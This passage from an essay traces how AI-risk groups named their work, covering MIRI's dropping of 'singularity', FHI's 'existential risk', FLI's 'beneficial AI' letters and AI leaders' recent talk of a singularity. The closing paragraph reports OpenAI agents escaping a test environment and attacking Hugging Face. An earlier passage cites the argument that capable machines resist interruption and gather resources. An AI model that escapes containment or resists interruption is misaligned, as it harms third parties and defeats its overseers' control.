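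Participants also gave probabilities for outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe", and many gave strong weight to both ends of the scale. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt", since the group was small and self-selected. The questionnaire used a neutral name for the technology and "existential catastrophe" for one possible outcome, so people could answer it without having any opinion about the singularity. Two years later the Singularity Institute put "machine intelligence" into its name, although it did not list FHI among the institutions whose names it took as models.

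Anders Sandberg, the FHI researcher who wrote up the poll with Bostrom, had examined the ideas attached to "singularity" in 2010. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cited that work in their 2012 chapter when they explained that people associated the word with "several claims and approaches we will not defend". This is good evidence of why they were careful with the word, but it doesn't establish that Sandberg wanted to avoid it.

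The Cambridge centre took its name from Bostrom's term. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), its founders were the astrophysicist and former Royal Society president Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and it focused mainly on the dangers of AI. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* wrote in early 2013 that the centre had received a lot of press but no funding, and had applied for a large grant jointly with FHI.

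Tallinn's role makes it hard to read the centre's name as a rejection of "singularity". He had defended the Singularity Institute to Karnofsky before it changed its name, and was evidently willing to work with people who used either word.

### Bostrom's reasons in 2014

In the opening pages of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom eventually explained why he avoided "singularity". He began with economic growth, citing Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in size among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another speed-up on the same scale would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom put little weight on this series, though Kurzweil might have rested his case on it. He wrote that his book was not about "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity.'"

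He then objected that people had used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had "accreted an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he proposed "dispensing with the 'singularity' word in favor of more precise terminology". He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, and above all the prospect of machine superintelligence. He wrote that the case for taking these ideas seriously did not need "curve-fitting exercises". He also thought an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew its probability was moderately small.

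Muehlhauser had made similar complaints two years earlier, when he asked LessWrong for a new name. Unlike him, Bostrom did not write that the word had lost him readers, colleagues or money, and he had no contract to honour. His remark explains the language of one book. It came nine years after the founding of FHI and twelve years after his first paper on existential risk, so we can't assume he had the same reasons in 2002.

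A few pages later, Bostrom recalled that after the disappointments of the late 1980s investors avoided anything branded "artificial intelligence", and "AI" became "an unwanted epithet" even among academics and their funders. This partly supports Joshua Fox's theory that MIRI had dropped two taboo words, but Bostrom was describing the period around 1990, and he used "AI" freely himself.

Six years after Bostrom dispensed with "singularity", Current Affairs still discussed his ideas under that heading in a critical essay, *The Singularity Prophets* (2020). According to the essay, Kurzweil popularized speculation about a utopian future of superintelligent machines, but Bostrom "succeeded in legitimizing" the subject.

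### Whether the optimism came along

The more detailed version of this criticism came from inside the field, from Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre. Their *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase the harm. They called the most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, utilitarianism (judging actions by the total well-being they produce) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the far future). Cremer and Kemp objected that this approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value rather than as human extinction, which they found especially troubling because researchers speak of humanity as a whole, while most people do not hold these values.

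Bostrom's papers support much of the charge. In 2002 he counted "technological arrest" as an existential disaster, which meant humanity could not avoid one without advanced technology. He wanted people to develop superintelligence early because it would help with other dangers, as Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000. He also noted that if a good future has to include most of the people now alive, the deaths of 150,000 people a day are part of an ongoing and perhaps existential disaster. Kurzweil argued for much the same future and expected people to reach it, while Bostrom included it in his definition of existential disaster as what people could lose.

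Bostrom did not share Kurzweil's belief that this future was inevitable. In the same paper he wrote that progress had stalled or reversed in many places for long periods, and warned that economic and technological progress may be less inevitable than it appears. The new term therefore avoided the fatalism people associated with "singularity", though its definition kept much of the hope.

Cremer and Kemp also thought that the framework might be vulnerable to "securitisation and misuse", which would let governments use talk of extinction to justify extreme measures. Bostrom had argued in his 2002 paper that if a country refused to help regulate self-replicating nanotechnology, others might have to use force against it, even before it had attacked anyone. By 2013 he was warning that somebody could exploit "speculative risk-mongering" to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties. Cremer and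 Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of how humans might go extinct from the question of which societies would be worth having, diversify the field, and make its policy recommendations more democratic.

One defender of the field objected that "utopian" was derogatory and misleading about how optimistic these researchers usually are. He or she also saw nothing wrong with one ethical outlook being common in a small field, since other outlooks are over-represented in many other fields. Another defender expected people with quite different values to reach similar conclusions if they thought that the future could hold much more value than the present and that we have a duty to protect it. Bostrom had made a similar case in 2013, arguing that we might owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us, and that religious believers could object to people destroying God's creation.

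These answers work well for extinction, which people of almost any moral view would want to prevent, and less well for permanent stagnation. By Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived contentedly on Earth for a million years, never came near technological maturity and then died out would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Many people would disagree because of their views on what makes a future good, without disputing the risks. Bostrom partly conceded this, writing that the concept is partly evaluative, like "democracy". But he thought that only flawed realization and subsequent ruination depended on value judgements, and he treated stagnation as a matter of fact. Calling stagnation a catastrophe is also a value judgement, even if whether humanity has stopped short of maturity may be a matter of fact.

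In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over it. The disputes were partly about whether funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, would stop supporting them and their institutions. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* in September 2024.

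### The closure of FHI

By then Oxford had closed FHI, which shut on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years. The institute said it had faced growing administrative difficulties within the Faculty of Philosophy, its home in the university. The faculty barred it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university said the closure resulted from its normal consideration of how to organize research. The freeze began before Cremer and Kemp published their paper, so their criticism cannot have caused it, and neither the institute nor the university attributed the closure to the vocabulary of existential risk.

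## Beneficial AI: the vocabulary of the Future of Life Institute, 2014 to 2026

FLI opened in 2014, the year after MIRI took its new name. Like FHI, it never had "singularity" in its name. Its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the Harvard student Viktoriya Krakovna, and CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Future of Life Institute*, FLI called its first public event "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks".

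FLI also used Bostrom's vocabulary of existential risk. In 2015 CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described FLI as a volunteer-run organization working to reduce existential risks, and in 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme for "existential risk reduction". But when it first approached AI researchers, it spoke of keeping AI "beneficial". In the epilogue of *Life 3.0* (2017), quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *Life 3.0*, Tegmark explained that he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working". People had been bickering about how worried to be, and he wanted them to agree on research projects that could start right away, even if they never settled that disagreement.

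### The Puerto Rico conference

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) calls the event "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" and lists its scientific organizers, who included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, were also organizers, and two of that panel's members, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, attended. The AAAI panel had treated people like Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and their MIRI colleagues as outsiders, but they attended this meeting as guests, and leading AI researchers had helped to arrange it.

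FLI invited no journalists and did not make the conference public until it was over. It also barred anyone from sharing a participant's talk or remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly.

The programme had four themes: the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, law and ethics, and the intelligence explosion, which was the most contentious. The organizers asked participants in the session on human-level AI to save questions about whether machines would have goals for the afternoon session, which was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave talks in the afternoon, and Yudkowsky and Vinge joined the panel. Vinge had given "singularity" its modern meaning, but the session used Good's term, "intelligence explosion".

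### "Robust and beneficial"

FLI published its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), within a week. The signatories wrote that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

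The signatories wrote of avoiding "potential pitfalls" but did not name any. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or the intelligence explosion. The signatories described larger benefits than risks. They thought the end of disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", which is close to what Kurzweil's publisher had promised in 2005, but they presented it as something people might achieve with the right research. They also wrote that nobody can predict what people might do once AI has magnified human intelligence. This is a mild version of Vinge's horizon, and few computer scientists would object to it.

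CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) had more than 70 signatories on 11 January. Besides Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman and DeepMind's founders, the list came to include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in neural networks, and Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser signed, and so did Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University, so people from both sides of the 2012 sale endorsed the same text. AAAI's magazine reprinted it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the editor noted nearly 7,000 signatures, many from AAAI Fellows. FLI's website now shows 11,251 signatures.

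Newspapers and technology sites were less careful with the wording. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research* reported an attempt "to combat the dangers of the technology" and reminded readers that Hawking had warned of the end of humanity. When Musk gave money a few days later, Engadget ran the headline *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015), after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The famous signatories brought attention to the letter, but they had already said more alarming things elsewhere, and reporters quoted those. That July, as a new *Terminator* film opened, Tegmark complained that its scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

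### Musk's ten million dollars

Musk said he donated because of who had signed the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, and he agreed with them. The letter does not contain the word "safety", so Musk was reading a little more into it than the signatories had written. According to CSER (2015), most of the $10 million would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

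Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) announced the first awards. FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, keeping $4 million for later. The total exceeds Musk's gift because Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000. The largest amount mentioned in Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* is $1.5 million for an Oxford and Cambridge research centre on AI policy. A study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" received $136,000. Three projects aimed to have machines learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour, and another aimed to make AI systems explain their decisions.

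The same list included a MIRI project, led by Benja Fallenstein, on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Seven years earlier, IEEE Spectrum had presented such ideas to its readers as a "creed". Now a MIRI researcher had a grant from the same programme as Dietterich, who wanted learning systems to notice when they encountered something their designers had not anticipated. Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, in which engineers work on acceleration first and then also need to think about steering. His comparison left out braking, and the programme did not require any researcher to stop building anything.

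### The intelligence explosion in the research agenda

The letter came with a longer document of the same title. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided their subject into short-term and long-term research. In both parts they asked the same four questions about an AI system:

- Verification: did the designers build the system right?
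- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can they stop outsiders from manipulating it?
- Control: if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?

Most of the short-term examples are familiar ones, such as self-driving cars and cyberattacks. The long-term part extends each question to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

"Intelligence explosion" appears only in the last paragraphs before the conclusion, mostly in quotations. Russell and colleagues quoted the AAAI panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion and its call for further research, then a question from Horvitz's study at Stanford about whether people might lose control of superintelligent machines. A reader who distrusted MIRI could see that researchers who doubted the explosion still thought it worth studying.

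The paper describes the mechanism much earlier, without naming it. In discussing verification, Russell and colleagues considered how to check a system that improves itself "possibly many times in succession", and cited Good and Vinge. They pointed out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that another system like itself is reliable. MIRI's first workshop had studied a closely related problem in 2012. Good's idea of runaway self-improvement had become an open problem in mathematical logic, which people could work on whether or not they expected it to happen.

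"Singularity" does not appear in the body of the paper. It occurs three times in the list of references, in the titles of Vinge's essay and a book by Murray Shanahan, and in a note that Steve Omohundro had given a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit. Russell and colleagues cited Omohundro's talk for the claim that a machine pursuing almost any task has reason to avoid interruption and to gather resources, which makes it harder to control.

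Tegmark does not seem to have particularly objected to the word. The reader's notes on his book *Life 3.0* at sive.rs reproduce a glossary that defines "Singularity" as "Intelligence explosion". He was firmer that it is a mistake to ask what will happen as if it were predestined, and wrote that people should instead ask what future they want.

### Making benefit part of the goal

Russell and colleagues wanted AI researchers to change what counts as success in their field. They wrote that for about twenty years the field had studied agents, systems that perceive and act, and had judged intelligence roughly by how well an agent makes decisions. A decision is good by this standard if it serves the agent's goal, so a machine that pursued a harmful goal very efficiently would still count as intelligent.

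Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This meets the robot's formal requirement but leaves the floor dirty. More intelligence would not help, because the robot would only dump and clean faster. The designers have to get the goal right, so benefit to people is part of designing the system well. Russell and colleagues presented this as a "significant expansion" of the field and concluded that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that AI's future impact is beneficial.

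Researchers could accept the vacuum cleaner argument without accepting anything strange, because most programmers have written software that did exactly what they specified and not what they wanted. A warning about extinction implies that their life's work may be a danger to everyone, and the obvious response is to stop or to get angry. The vacuum cleaner argument leaves them with more work to do, using skills they already have. Tegmark told GeekWire that thinking through what might go wrong "isn't scaremongering – it's basic engineering", and credited it with getting people to the Moon.

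This probably helped FLI, though it is hard to say how much. Selman credited progress in AI with changing his colleagues' minds. The organizers of the Puerto Rico conference also had more standing among computer scientists than the Singularity Institute ever did, and might have collected many signatures even for a blunter letter.

The friendly wording did not protect them from hostility either. People called the research agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues "vigorously" contested. Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF, wrote a report accusing the letter's supporters of "Luddite-induced paranoia". In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) found this bizarre and complained that it contradicted what experts had told a panel Atkinson had chaired. Calling Bengio or Norvig a Luddite is plainly silly, but the same charge would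 have been easier to make against an institute with no working AI researchers.

### What a signature shows

People could sign the open letter without believing in superintelligence. In the longer paper, Russell and colleagues asked readers only to accept that the chance of very capable AI was not negligible. They compared the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

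Signing the letter did not require even that much. Someone who cared only about the safety of self-driving cars could sign it in good conscience, and so could someone who thought the intelligence explosion was a fantasy. Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell and Boden had all belonged to the sceptical AAAI panel and signed the letter six years later. Their signatures don't show whether they had changed their minds, because the letter was compatible with their old opinion.

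It would be a mistake to assume that all 8,000 people who had signed by early 2016 feared extinction. The Singularity Institute's name had suggested beliefs that its staff did not hold. "Beneficial AI" can mislead in a different way, by making people with very different opinions seem to agree.

### Beneficial to whom?

The word's breadth is also the main objection to it. Almost everyone favours beneficial AI, including people who want opposite things from it. The letter's explanation, that systems must do what "we" want, leaves open who "we" are. An autonomous weapon that always hits its target does what its owner wants, and a program that replaces a thousand clerks benefits the shareholders of the firm that buys it. The explanation covers only reliability, which is a different property from benefit.

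Russell and colleagues admitted that "beneficial" has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that a system which meets its specification will be beneficial. They also warned that automation might widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender. They wanted economists to study how to prevent this, but they did not include it in the meaning of the word. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in New Left Review, Impett complained that Tegmark had more to say about the Milky Way than about the role of AI in global capitalism. Impett also noted that a whole chapter imagines using an intelligence explosion to colonize space. Tegmark's hopes were about as large as Kurzweil's, even if he described them in different terms.

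FLI gave a partial answer in January 2017 at a second conference, held at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes five days of meetings, beginning with a workshop for the researchers FLI had funded. The participants produced 23 principles under three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The first principle takes up Russell's argument and makes beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence, the goal of AI research. Others hold that AI should benefit as many people as possible and that its economic gains should be widely shared. The last would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization.

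These principles call for AI to benefit everyone, but they don't explain what should happen when one group's benefit is another's loss, who decides, or what anyone can do about a company that ignores the principles. Still, the longer-term principles refer openly to superintelligence and existential risks, which the 2015 letter had left out. FLI could include these subjects after two years of working with the same researchers.

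### From research to prohibition

In 2017 Tegmark was still not advocating slower research on making AI powerful. He told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted faster research on safety as well. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) reported that FLI gave $2 million of Musk's money to ten more projects the next year. The already familiar words "beneficial" and "robust" now described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as people.

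The change came in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk. No laboratory paused. Six months later, Tegmark explained that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and said he had not expected the letter to stop them (The Guardian, 2023).

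If Tegmark was right about the race, a better definition of the field's goal would not be enough, because a researcher who accepts it still works for a company that fears its competitors. FLI's later statements address governments and the public more than researchers. They are also much easier to test than the goal of beneficial AI. For example, anyone could see that the pause had not happened.

In October 2025 FLI released its Statement on Superintelligence (its website gives the date as 22 September). The signatories, 134,015 by the website's count, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signing does commit a person at least to the view that superintelligence is possible enough to be worth forbidding. It doesn't commit them to a belief in extinction,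 since someone might sign because they worry about unemployment or dislike the companies involved. The demand for public support also goes further than Asilomar had toward settling who decides.

By 2026 FLI had moved to a new adjective, "pro-human". In March it released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), after a meeting in New Orleans in late January. The declaration repeats the demand for a prohibition and adds that powerful systems must have an off-switch and that nobody should design AI that can "autonomously self-improve". The last rule would outlaw Good's feedback loop, which the Singularity Institute had set out to build in 2000. The preamble criticizes "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. That description fits Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines fairly well, along with much of the transhumanism from which Bostrom's vocabulary came.

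The mix of signatories had changed as well. It includes Bengio and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who both signed in 2015, but also Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. According to Ground News' summary, *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the organizers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, whose money had started FLI's grants, and invited unions and religious groups.

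The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported that 83 percent of Americans in its polling agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". This is weak evidence of support for anything specific, because the sentence is nearly as hard to oppose as "beneficial AI". A separate result, that 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, means more because some people in the industry openly reject that position. FLI also began an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and planned to spend up to $8 million on it, more than it had awarded to the 37 research teams in 2015.

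The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supported the spirit of the declaration and attached its own statement. The institute was mainly concerned about work, and it urged people not to "concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable".

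## What changed once the word was gone, and who uses it now, 2013 to 2026

People who wanted the Singularity Institute to change its name hoped scientists would stop dismissing it on sight and donors would be less embarrassed to support it. Donors did give more after January 2013. The table lists the gifts and grants in the institute's tax returns, which ProPublica has collected. It leaves out ticket sales and money from selling the Summit.

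| Year | Contributions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | |
| 2011 | $664,211 | −12% |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | +51% |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | +32% |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | −7% |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | +28% |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | +44% |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | +157% |

Contributions doubled between 2011 and 2013, but slightly more than half of the rise came in 2012, when the institute still had its old name and Karnofsky was advising people not to donate to it. The tax years don't separate the two names cleanly, because the winter fundraiser opened on the day the institute announced the sale, so some December donors knew the name would be dropped. In 2014, the institute's first full year as MIRI, contributions fell.

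MIRI's funding grew strongly from 2015, but by then a lot besides the name had changed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out, the Puerto Rico conference had brought Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with leading AI researchers, and progress in machine perception was changing those researchers' minds. Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016. If MIRI received all of it that year, the grant made up 72 percent of the year's increase in funding.

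After that, much of MIRI's money came from a few people who had become rich from cryptocurrency. Its list of donors who have each given at least $500,000 includes Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and three anonymous Ethereum investors, one of whom gave in 2017, another in 2018 and 2021, and the third in 2026. Two others on the list, Tallinn and Thiel's foundation, had backed the institute before the name change. In 2021, MIRI took in $25,771,321, or 44 percent of all its contributions from 2013 to 2024. In 2024 it received $595,907, less than the Singularity Institute had raised in 2011. It still had $15.2 million in net assets and may not have been asking for much, but there is no sign here that the wider public had been waiting for a more respectable name before donating.

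### What reviewers still objected to

The institute had also hoped to recruit mathematicians and computer scientists. In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky to discuss strategy, along with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who both later advised Open Philanthropy. Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, records Muehlhauser saying that technical research got much more traction with academics than strategy research did, and attracted cleverer people. He credited the kind of work MIRI was doing and did not mention the new name.

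His guests disagreed with MIRI's ideas. Yudkowsky thought engineers would have to design a powerful AI for safety from the beginning, because one bad change could permanently distort the purpose of a system that rewrites itself. Steinhardt thought engineers could add safety later if researchers had done enough technical work on it first. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a neural network for vision that nobody understood. They could debate these questions without asking whether MIRI believed in Kurzweil's curves.

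Three years later, Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research more formally. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy, most of them about how a machine should reason when it can't work out whether a logical statement is true. Steinhardt, Amodei and two other advisers reviewed the four that had been written up, with help from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, on Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the work mattered.

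The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one admired a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. That objection has held up, since the systems people now worry about were built with deep learning. The verdict is harder to interpret because MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, since they lacked the time for enough discussion.

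Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended the $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its judgement, and it wanted to reward MIRI for describing the problem of giving machines the right goals when few others were interested.

Open Philanthropy also called MIRI's communication style "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic". In its view, MIRI had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". A LessWrong reader had imagined in 2012 that a famous researcher might hesitate to be linked with the singularity, and by 2016 a funder that wanted the field to grow was describing the same hesitation about MIRI. The institute had dropped a name with a bad reputation, but its neutral new name had acquired a reputation of its own within about three years. Open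 Philanthropy also noted that MIRI had little contact with academia and almost no practical experience of machine learning.

### Asking scientists without saying the word

The institute's critics in 2012 had said that scientists would reject its claims under any name. At about that time, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran a survey and tried to avoid terms that would link the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives "singularity" as an example of such a term. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their list of terms to avoid also included "artificial intelligence", though they used it in the questionnaire's title.

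A survey sent to 549 people in late 2012 and 2013 received 170 replies, including 29 from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The median estimate among those 29 was a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and a 50 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that. On average, they gave an 8 percent probability that the long-run result would be an "existential catastrophe". Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence put the probability of catastrophe at 24 percent, and the chance that machines would greatly surpass people within those 30 years at 90 percent.

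When asked in neutral language, prominent researchers gave answers that were milder than the institute's, though far from ridicule. The AAAI panel had sounded more dismissive in 2009, but it gave a collective verdict, while the survey asked individuals for probabilities. Of the hundred authors surveyed, 71 did not reply.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, was one of the people who refused. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Although Müller and Bostrom had removed the word "singularity", he still thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. They then pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no support to the suspicion that silent experts expected such machines later than those who had replied, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

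Other scientists reacted as Dreyfus did. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 the panel that wrote the first report of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, which Horvitz had started, saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Ng and the panel dismissed the danger mostly because they thought it was far away. A different name could not answer that objection, but progress in AI could, and the objection has since become harder to defend.

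The survey also suggests that scientists' reactions depend on more than wording. Everyone got the same carefully worded questions, but 65 percent of the people at the Oxford conferences answered, compared with 10 percent of a Greek professional association. Müller and Bostrom, who had organized or hosted the conferences, thought the difference reflected whether people knew who was asking. The Greek members also got the request through a mailing list, which is easier to ignore than a personal email.

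Müller and Bostrom could have measured the effect of the word "singularity" by sending half of the people they surveyed a version that used it and comparing the replies. They wanted a high response rate and had no reason to spoil half of the sample. Their decision to leave the word out shows that they expected it to bias people, but not how much it would have.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

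MIRI gave up its other early term, "Friendly AI", more gradually. Yudkowsky still used it at the October 2013 meeting, where his next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. By 2015, MIRI had a grant from FLI for research on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. In 2016, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about "the value alignment problem" as early as 2001, when Yudkowsky called it Friendly AI.

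"Alignment" later became the common name for the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It had some clear advantages over "Friendly". LessWrong readers had warned in 2012 that "Friendly" made outsiders think of robots designed to befriend people. "Alignment" describes a relation between what a machine pursues and what somebody wanted, rather than the machine's character, so a researcher can look for a mismatch in an ordinary program without imagining anything superhuman.

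Company leaders also adopted "alignment". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defined the alignment problem as guaranteeing that AI systems act toward "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He cited social media feeds as a present-day alignment failure because they satisfy people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. But the term, like "beneficial" before it, left a question open, which Altman raised in an interview quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026): "aligned to whose values?"

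He also said that he gets nervous when he hears people think they have solved alignment well enough because "their model is a nice guy". Amodei has written that Anthropic's guiding document for its Claude models encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person. This is closer to a friendly machine than to a guarantee about goals, so the idea behind the old term has outlasted the term itself.

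Newer organizations have mostly chosen plain names. AI Impacts, a research project that began in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety, which opened in San Francisco in 2022, have nearly the same names as two of the four that Muehlhauser suggested in June 2012. This may mean only that the names were obvious. Other plainly named groups include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, one of MIRI's largest donors, and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Plain words can also go out of favour. Britain's government named its testing body the AI Safety Institute, then changed "Safety" to "Security" in 2025.

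### The word comes back

While these groups avoided "singularity", the leaders of AI companies took it up. Altman published an essay titled *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He began it with "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and wrote that the change was turning out much less weird than it seemed it should be.

Altman didn't define the singularity, and he used all three of its older senses. The event horizon comes from Vinge. The slow "merge" and the "one smooth curve" of technological progress, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind, come from Kurzweil. Altman also described Good's loop when he wrote that people were using AI to do faster AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that such mixtures contradict themselves. Altman's does, because if nobody can see past the horizon and we are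 already past it, he had no grounds for predicting that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

The essay is also an example of what the institute had feared the word would suggest. Altman foresaw "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy, and expected people to adapt to the loss of whole classes of jobs. He did say that the alignment problem has to come first, and that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use a system. Zvi, who takes the danger of AI very seriously in his newsletter, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. He objected to the reassurance more than to the word.

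Elon Musk used the word more often. In January 2026, as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, he said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". According to LaPresse (2026), he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", and expected an era of extraordinary abundance. His host was Peter Diamandis, who had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. The institute had worried that the word was costing it money, but Musk's use of it did no visible harm to xAI's fundraising.

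Weeks later Musk seemed to put the world at an earlier stage. When AI agents began posting to one another on Moltbook, a social network made for them, he wrote that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). Electrek (2026), which covers electric cars, pointed out that Musk had predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, then by 2026. It saw his latest claims as an attempt to tie Tesla, whose sales were falling, to the excitement about AI.

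Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google-owned DeepMind, was more cautious. He ended Google's 2026 developer conference by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that Google had debated the phrase "back and forth", and that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". That definition makes his statement hard to dispute, because it would apply to any era.

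In July Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The interview came out days after the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group whether the attack proved Altman right. Jackson said that losing control of an AI would be only part of a singularity, and that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. He said these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

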